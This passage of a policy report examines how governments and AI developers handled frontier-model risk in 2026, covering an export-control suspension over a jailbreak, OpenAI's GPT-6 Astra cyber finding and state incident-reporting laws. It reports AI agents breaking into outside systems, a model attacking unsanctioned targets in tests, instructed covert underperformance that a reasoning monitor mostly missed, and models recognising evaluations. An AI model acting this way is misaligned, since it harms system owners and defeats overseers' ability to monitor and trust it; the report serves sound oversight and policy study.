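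The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 could not have done what the export-control order did. Officials were still designing the review, it concerned models not yet on the market, and Anthropic could have declined to take part. Export control law, which the executive order did not change, applies whether or not a company agrees.

The license requirement also gave the government bargaining power. In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded three commitments from Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, which would let them examine each separately before a launch. The text of the June order included none of these commitments.

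It is unclear whether the order was lawful. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in particular countries, including Russia and China, but applied to every foreign national. It did not identify any military-intelligence use, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

Another question in the essay is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Commerce could reply that foreign rivals who collect enough answers can train their own models on them, which Anthropic itself has complained about.

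Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, partly because a model's answers might count as controlled technical information. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court very little time to answer the question.

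### The request to OpenAI

The administration handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more gently in the same weeks. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was first previewing the model with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. According to The Next Web (2026), Bloomberg reported a stricter arrangement in which the government approved each customer's access.

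| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | License requirement with penalties | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Reported reason | A way round the safeguards | The model's advanced abilities |
| Who had access | At first nobody, then approved institutions for Mythos 5 | A small group of partners |
| End | After 18 days | General release planned "in the coming weeks" |

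OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and developers. The company had a commercial interest in objecting, but the objection has some merit, since the request had no published criteria and no fixed end. On 3 July Axios still described GPT-5.6 as on hold, with OpenAI in daily technical discussions about its release. By then Fable 5 was back on sale despite its reported jailbreak, while GPT-5.6 remained restricted because of its ability, although it had no publicly reported safeguard failure.

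OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but the threat of government action made it only weakly voluntary. When OpenAI announced the preview, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, and a person familiar with the June order had already told Axios that no company would now defy the White House. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

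### Acting first and testing later

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the government. If officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, they should stop access first and judge the technical merits later. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a working jailbreak can spread online within hours. The warning also came from a company that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and if Sacks's account is right, officials asked for a voluntary fix first. If a government had to accept a developer's word that a problem is minor, it would have very little control over serious problems.

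This justifies a short pause, but not keeping the evidence from Anthropic, which already knew about Amazon's finding and was best placed to check it. It also doesn't explain why the pause lasted 18 days. Herrera and Nolan reported that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, a demand no developer could have met. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at Commerce, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that there is never a permanent, foolproof fix. He also warns that weak controls let dangerous technology reach adversaries, while excessive ones cost American companies revenue and send their customers to foreign competitors.

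The lack of a stated standard bothered members of both parties. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the bodies that had prepared them. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, what would lead it to lift the restriction, and who would decide. Axios later reported that various agency heads gradually approved the changes, which answers the last question only vaguely.

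In its statement on the night of the suspension, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company and its critics in the administration therefore differed less about whether the government may stop a model than about what it must show before doing so.

An emergency power could address most of both sides' concerns if it expired quickly. Officials could restrict a model based on a credible report, but the restriction would end after perhaps seven days unless a government evaluator had reproduced the finding and shown that the model gave users more capability than other available models did. The company would see the evidence immediately and could appeal to someone outside the department that issued the order. The evaluator could ask for one extension if a complicated finding needed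 more time.

The restriction could also have been narrower. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks remedies proportionate to the problems it finds. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A temporary order could have required Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 while testers worked, and left Fable 5 available for everything else. Glasswing's partners could have kept using Mythos 5 to repair their software in the meantime.

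Lutnick's 30 June letter reserved Commerce's right to reimpose the export-control requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but gave no criteria for doing so. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter also guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal, and that it applies only to Anthropic. Other developers still had no published standard for what kind of jailbreak would lead to their models being taken offline.

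## OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra reached its Critical cyber threshold

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyber ability, the higher of two levels in its safety policy. It began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI had published this standard more than a year before the model reached it, whereas Anthropic had no published standard to check Fable 5 against when the Commerce Department restricted that model. OpenAI set the threshold, did most of the testing and made the decision. Outside testers, including UK AISI, supplied evidence but had no vote.

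### What "Critical" means and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangerous abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger.

A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but no human help, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one with strong defenses. The second condition is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for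 cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical model, because a Critical model could do serious harm before it is released. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

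OpenAI staff run automated tests with score levels fixed in advance and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. It then assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

This chain of command is much like the Pentagon's for weapons, and it leaves little doubt about who is responsible. But unlike the Pentagon, which buys the weapon, OpenAI is selling the model. Outside testing takes place only if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

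### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, but gave no scores. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model.

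OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites both the break-in and the early Astra results as reasons to strengthen OpenAI's safeguards. The company kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

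OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the formal finding four days later. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws that CAISI and UK AISI had used on Kimi K3. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws during the test. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that Astra could find and exploit new flaws "across many well-protected systems", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

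OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, describes the strongest evidence in more detail. OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. Its attack on the operating system succeeded in less than 12 hours.

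| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (analyzing programs without their source code, best of four tries) | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench (breaking software like OpenAI's own) | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (attacks on real software and hardware) | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks, solved at least once) | Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

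### Did Astra meet the definition?

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a working attack on the latest release of a popular database system, so Astra was clearly dangerous to a lot of real software. People can reasonably disagree about whether that software counts as hardened.

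The word "many" in the threshold is also open to interpretation. OpenAI's own expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited Irregular's results and argued that the model had not yet reached the threshold. OpenAI applied the label anyway, which is decent evidence that it took its threshold seriously.

The Critical label partly served OpenAI's interests, because customers can also take it as a sign that the model is very capable. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the perfect ExploitBench score among the model's achievements. The system card warns that the same score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw the testers had given it and succeeded with a different one that it remembered.

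### The missing Critical standard

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development. OpenAI's 2025 framework tied safeguard requirements to a High standard, and the company expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. OpenAI does not appear to have published a later version before it released Astra.

In August, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated its training systems, and set up monitors that can page a human to stop a task. It also required new models to pass behavior tests before staff could use them. These measures may amount to a Critical standard, but OpenAI did not publish them as one, so outsiders can't tell when the halt should have started or what ended it. The company restarted a large training run four days before it declared Astra Critical, and explained that new safety and security requirements were in place by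 then.

At release, OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92 percent under Daybreak Blue.

Astra also refused 91.5 percent of a set of hacking requests written to trick it, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers provide a further safeguard when the model doesn't refuse. Four private firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found some jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company says it addressed them. In June, the Commerce Department had restricted Fable 5 because of a single reported jailbreak.

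The Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership agreed. The published version of their reasoning is a summary because the full report contains details that could help attackers.

### What governments knew before the release

OpenAI submitted Astra for the voluntary US review, but the outcome is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA designated it a covered frontier model. Astra would very likely meet any sensible hacking threshold. If OpenAI gave officials the model after its 7 August statement, they had at most 27 days with it before the release began. The release is weak evidence of what they concluded, since the review could not block it.

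More is public about the British test, in which UK AISI measured whether Astra would attack systems that nobody had asked it to attack. The Critical definition does not cover this. UK AISI gave the model difficult hacking tasks in a test environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk.

According to the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The clearer instructions cut the rate thirtyfold, but Astra would still attack outside targets in about four of every thousand runs on tasks this difficult.

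On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 percent for a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 12 and 29.2 percent, since the 95 percent interval around the 12 percent figure runs from about 9 to 15 percent. The institute probably changed the scenarios or the way it counted attacks.

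OpenAI and the British government's testers therefore both knew about the behavior before OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's account of the institute's work does not include the 29.2 percent figure. It is unclear whether ministers or American officials had seen either result by 3 September.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The company placed a tempting but forbidden target beside some very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the target in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never tried. OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date.

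Both results can be right because OpenAI modeled its test on the Hugging Face break-in, while UK AISI based its test on attacks on open-source projects. A model might behave well in one setting and badly in the other. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to add that an absence of failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The British result is also uncertain, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and may be more careful when it believes the targets are real. The institute was running more experiments to test this.

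OpenAI's own test alone would have given a much more reassuring picture of Astra's behavior. This is the best example in the Astra case of why a second evaluator is worth having.

### When "not crossed" is the harder claim

The Critical cyber finding is well supported because it rests on attacks that worked. OpenAI also concluded that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI research. Those conclusions depend on low scores, and OpenAI's tests gave a new reason to be wary of low scores.

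In tests, OpenAI told Astra to deliberately underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning detected this on fewer than 11 percent of the affected questions, compared with nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model underperforming covertly. The tests showed no sign that Astra did so without instructions. Still, a regulator told that a model like this had not crossed a threshold would want to know how the company had ruled out covert underperformance.

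The framework recommends either a testing method that overcomes such behavior or a cautious upper estimate of the model's real score. OpenAI did something similar in biology by counting each refused question as correct, which raised one score from 63 to 90 percent, above the threshold for High. This works for refusals because evaluators can see them, but a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer.

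### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

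One reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if its rivals continue. Withdrawing a promise in public is also more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it later. However, Anthropic was among the companies that promised at Seoul not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise had no exception for a close race, when a company is most tempted to continue.

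An exception in OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

A company can also change what a threshold means without rewording it, by changing the tests. In the Astra system card, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical biological ability and added three new ones. One good reason was that, in one of the old tests, some early versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the software. Readers could check that the switch did not affect the verdict only because OpenAI chose to publish the old results one last time. Astra scored 0 percent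 on a test with a limit of 30, and 11 percent on one with a limit of 90.

Both cases suggest that a company's threshold is best read as a statement of its current intentions. This is useful because customers, employees and journalists can hold the company to it, but a government that plans around the threshold should expect it to change, probably when competition is most intense.

### Knowledge and self-interest

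Companies have advantages as evaluators. OpenAI could run Astra for 41 hours against one browser, with up to 64 helper agents, and read its private reasoning throughout. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours on high-end chips. OpenAI also issued a public warning overnight after reaching its conclusion, while the EU's AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert from its scientific panel.

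The outside testers had much less to work with. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. It found that Astra often recognized it was being tested, including in about half of samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of bad behavior it saw to be substantial evidence either way. UK AISI could not finish testing how well monitors would catch Astra when it worked as an agent. In some long simulated attacks, up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries the institute expected were missing.

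But these advantages are mostly in measuring. They don't show that a company should also decide how much danger is acceptable, or whether its own safeguards are good enough. The OpenAI leaders who made those judgments were also responsible for a company with a finished product to sell. Astra was on its way to customers two days after the Critical finding, which left outsiders almost no time to question it.

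OpenAI showed some caution and candor. It delayed parts of the work, published an unflattering result from UK AISI, and admitted that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It promised not to accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit", but did not say what the limit was.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

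An embedded evaluator could solve many of the problems Apollo and UK AISI had. With permanent access, it could run long tests, see models the company uses only internally, and examine a new version on the day it appears. In August, such an evaluator could have checked whether OpenAI's new controls were in place before the training run restarted. It could also have investigated why OpenAI and UK AISI reached opposite conclusions about Astra's behavior.

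The evaluator could not have delayed the release, and its independence would depend on the terms of its work. If the company chooses the evaluator, pays it and approves what it publishes, the evaluator is close to being another internal team. Its report could go to an outside body and the company's leadership at the same time, as in American weapons testing. UK AISI would be an obvious recipient in Britain, as would CAISI in the United States if Congress required it to report its findings.

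The second remedy was outside auditing, which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies accepted in the White House accord of 29 September. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Auditors usually check whether a company has followed its own rules, so an auditor could usefully have asked OpenAI for the Critical standard that its framework requires. But if a company drops a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, an auditor who checks it against the new policy will find nothing wrong.

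Auditing would be a much stronger check if the companies had to give, for example, 60 days' notice before weakening a threshold and explain the change to a government body. They could still strengthen a threshold without notice, so the rule would preserve the speed OpenAI showed on 7 August and delay only the changes that deserve suspicion.

The visible follow-up has been modest. The path that the Super Intelligence Force set in October for carrying out the accord is only a plan for audits. Outside evaluators also have work to do before they take on more dangerous models. The AI Security Institute disclosed in August that an agent had behaved in unsanctioned ways during one of its routine cyber tests. On 1 October the institute described security changes to its frontier evaluations and acknowledged that work remained. A company could fairly ask to see those changes before giving outsiders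 permanent access to a model like Astra.

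## State reporting laws and proposals for early warning

OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026 was voluntary. No American AI law appears to have required the company to tell a government that week that its model might have reached the Critical level. Three state laws come closest, requiring developers of the largest models to send certain reports to a state office. These laws mostly concern accidents. Researchers have proposed ways to provide earlier warning, and in October federal agencies published voluntary advice on reporting.

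### Three laws on one pattern

California acted first with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul thought New York's RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she signed it in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to change it. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July and complained that Congress had not passed anything similar, the Springfield Business Journal reports.

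The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The compute threshold is ten times the European Union's and about 30 times the compute used to train DeepSeek V3. None of the three laws lets the state designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

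Every frontier developer must report incidents and publish some basic facts when it releases a model. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments, and only they face penalties for failing to report. A well-funded start-up with few customers would therefore break the law by hiding an incident, but the state could not fine it under these acts.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
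|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one occurred |
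| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
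| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | From 2028 |

The Illinois statute sets a 2028 start date only for the framework and the audit. The summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could give the impression that every duty under the statute starts that year.

The offices have little power to act on the reports they receive. They review the reports, may pass them to other parts of government, and must publish yearly accounts of incidents without identifying details. None of them can test a model, require a safeguard or delay a release because of a report. If a large developer breaks the rules, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. A million dollars is a small sum for a company like OpenAI, although a lawsuit would also bring unwelcome publicity.

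### Accidents and test results

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

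A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or escaping control.

The first three kinds of incident require harm to have happened already. The fourth does not, but it excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. A perfect score on a hacking test is therefore not an incident. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified. There is no sign that it injured anyone or did damage on that scale, so it would have counted only if the agents deceived OpenAI's own monitoring.

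Officials can still learn of test results, but more slowly. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may wait until the day of the release to do this, so an official who relied on the summaries would learn about any danger at the same time as the model's first customers.

The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are more promising, because they can cover a model that nobody outside the company has seen. But a company whose model crossed a threshold the day after it filed a summary could wait about three months to report it. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, and at that rate it would grow by more than half during the wait.

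A company's own framework can also create a duty, because each law penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its framework. In its 2024 policy, for example, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level (Pistillo and Stix, 2024, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*). A state could enforce such a promise if it appeared in a framework published under one of these laws. The company could remove the promise, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

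None of the three laws requires a developer to report that a model has crossed a capability threshold as such. The EU's duty to notify comes closer, but it is not tied to a particular danger. Under President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, the Commerce Department proposed that developers report quarterly on their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

An employee may be able to warn officials before the company does. California and Illinois protect staff who assess or manage these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. A tester whose employer ignored an alarming result could probably use this protection. New York's act has no equivalent section.

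### Who may change the definitions

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 2027. It sends recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favor basing the definitions on compute rather than test scores. The yearly review doesn't cover "critical safety incident", whose definition leaves out test results.

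New York's office can recommend updates to any part of its act in yearly reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency can do the same from 2029. New York's office can also write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It probably couldn't change the 10²⁶ threshold by rule, since the threshold is in the statute, but it might be able to require reports of test results.

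### A clearinghouse for dangerous abilities

The most detailed plan for handling such reports, in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), predates all three laws. It borrows loosely from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw often tells the maker privately so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. An AI capability is "dual-use" if it could seriously threaten public safety but might also help defenders.

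Their plan has three roles. "Finders", such as AI companies and independent researchers, report a dangerous ability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the important ones to "defenders", which include agencies responsible for particular dangers and companies that can help. Defenders should receive these reports as early as possible and before the ability becomes public. For instance, if a company found before release that its model could hack into power plants, the company and the government could first use the model to find and repair the plants' weaknesses.

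The defenders are the most useful part of the plan, because a report achieves very little if the office that receives it has no responsibility to act on it. O'Brien and colleagues found that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act on their own. They wanted the president or Congress to name a lead agency for each group of defenders, and they wanted developers and agencies to agree on common terms for sorting reports by urgency.

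Congress does not appear to have created the coordinator. CAISI has performed part of the role as the industry's contact for testing, but it cannot require reports. The plan took its definition of a dangerous ability from Biden's order, and the definition disappeared from federal policy along with the order. Many of the experts interviewed for the plan had already called the existing definitions too vague.

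### Warnings before the threshold

Pistillo and Stix, who worked at Apollo Research, want developers to start reporting before a model reaches a dangerous ability. They would divide each dangerous ability into precursors and arrange these in zones leading up to a "red line", the point at which the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A developer would report a precursor to the national AI safety institute as soon as it found one in internal testing, before releasing the model. The institute would protect the information more strictly as models approached the red line, and classify it if necessary. It would also share findings with foreign institutes that could keep them secure.

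UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack shows how this could work. If the first zone had begun at an average of 16 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 would have triggered a report, although it had not completed the attack. Officials would then have known that the next generation of models might complete it. That would have been a good time to warn companies with weak defenses. The warning would fail if a model gained the early and late skills together, as Barnett and Thiergart feared.

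In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to share details with "trusted actors", and Pistillo and Stix present their plan as a way to make those commitments more specific. None of the earlier voluntary agreements they reviewed required companies to share information before release. OpenAI, for instance, published GPT-4o's system card nearly three months after releasing the model in May 2024.

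No group of governments appears to have adopted the zones. Google's "early warning alert threshold" is based on a similar idea, but Google set it on its own. The plan also assumed that the institutes would be stable and trusted recipients, which was more plausible in 2024, before CAISI's leadership changes and the instruction to stop publishing.

### A checklist for the report itself

A report also has to contain enough information for readers to judge the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for how AI companies report tests of chemical and biological abilities, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. The developer would publish the information in its model report, usually at release, so that outside experts could judge the quality of the tests. STREAM therefore does not provide early warning, but a developer could use the same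 criteria for a private report sent earlier.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three predate STREAM, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether companies adopted it. No leading developer appears to have committed publicly to meeting all 28 criteria. Each state law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, which could slightly encourage such commitments if companies treat STREAM as one of those practices.

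### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train or test AI agents. NIST's testing center helped write them. An article in the National Law Review describes the three practices on reporting:

- **Tell the people affected.** Companies should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if that system was only a route to another target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident.
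- **Tell the government.** Companies should first make any reports the law requires, including to CISA and law enforcement. They should then voluntarily share information with NIST's testing center and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.
- **Tell the public.** Companies should publish information when and where the rules require it.

The practices apply to near misses and to any "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The federal definition is much broader than the states' because it doesn't require an injury. It would cover an agent that broke out of a test and was caught quickly. It excludes actions caused by an attacker who planted instructions for the agent. It also excludes a high score from a model that took no such actions, so crossing a capability threshold alone still isn't a reason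 to report.

According to a National Law Review article, the practices set no deadline for these voluntary reports, but courts and companies will probably still treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If they do, a company that waited several weeks to tell a victim might have to justify the delay.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

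During that time, Australian officials could not act on what OpenAI knew. With that information, they could have checked which records the agent had reached, preserved their logs and looked for the weakness it had used. Some of that work gets harder as systems overwrite old logs. If the weakness was still open, other people could also have used it.

The American state laws would probably not have helped. Under those laws, access to a portal counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to serious harm or involves a particular kind of deception. Even if the access had qualified, the report would have gone to a California state office, which the state's law does not require to tell a foreign government. The federal practices advise companies to notify the owner of a compromised system, but they came out five weeks after OpenAI had notified the owner.

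OpenAI may have had a decent reason to wait, since a company needs time to establish what its agent did and a mistaken report to a foreign government would cause alarm. To reduce this problem, the company could send a short notice within 72 hours with the system's name, the time of access and a contact, then its full findings later. The state laws already allow developers to amend an incident report.

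Developers and governments would also need to agree in advance on where to send the notice. A developer could contact Australia's health officials, its cyber defense agency or its AI safety institute, and each might assume that another was handling the problem. New York and Illinois require every large developer to name three contacts for officials. Each government could likewise name one office, staffed day and night, to receive notices from developers anywhere.

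### From a score to a report

A good channel is of limited use if the message is "Model X scored 7 out of 20 on HospitalRange." A minister might reasonably conclude that the model usually fails and is therefore safe. The table below gives the same result in a form a minister could act on. The model, test and figures are invented.

| Item | Report to the health minister (invented example) |
|---|---|
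| Finding | Model X can take over a simulated hospital network without human help. This meets the company's own threshold, which is success in any attempt. |
| Task | A 30-step attack that starts with one stolen staff password and ends with control of patient records. Nobody was defending the network. |
| Result | 7 successes in 20 attempts, or 35 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from 18 to 57 percent. |
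| Elicitation effort | Two engineers worked for ten days with the model's refusals switched off. Scores were still rising when the budget ran out, so a determined attacker might do better. |
| Human comparison | Four of five professional security testers finished the task, typically in 18 hours. The model typically took 3 hours. |
| Earlier models | The best previous model succeeded once in 20 attempts. |
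| Safeguards | The version planned for release succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts. Specialists who spent 40 hours trying to bypass its safeguards got through 9 of the 30 steps. |
| Who has checked | The company ran all the tests. No outside evaluator has repeated them. |
| Decision needed | The company plans to release the model in 21 days. By Friday, the minister must decide whether to ask for a two-week delay while hospitals fix the weaknesses used in the test. |
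| What would change the advice | If an outside evaluator bypasses the safeguards, ask for a longer delay. If most hospitals have already fixed the weaknesses, no delay is needed. |

The 13 failures should not reassure the minister much, because an attacker who tried three times would have about a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The safeguarded version's result is more reassuring, but a version with a true success rate of 14 percent would still fail 20 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. The minister would also want an outside evaluator to repeat at least the safeguard test, because the company has an interest in meeting its launch date.

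The minister can make this decision without understanding scaffolding or confidence intervals in detail, but someone on the minister's staff does need that understanding and should get a technical annex that meets a standard like STREAM. The report should name the decision even when the evaluator has no view on what the minister should choose, because otherwise the minister may treat the report as interesting background.

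### Leaks, liability and overwhelmed officials

The most obvious objection to early reporting is that the reports could leak. A description of how a model broke into a hospital's network would help criminals, and competitors would want to know what an unreleased model can do. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests and limit who can read the summaries. But sharing these documents with more offices creates more places to steal them from.

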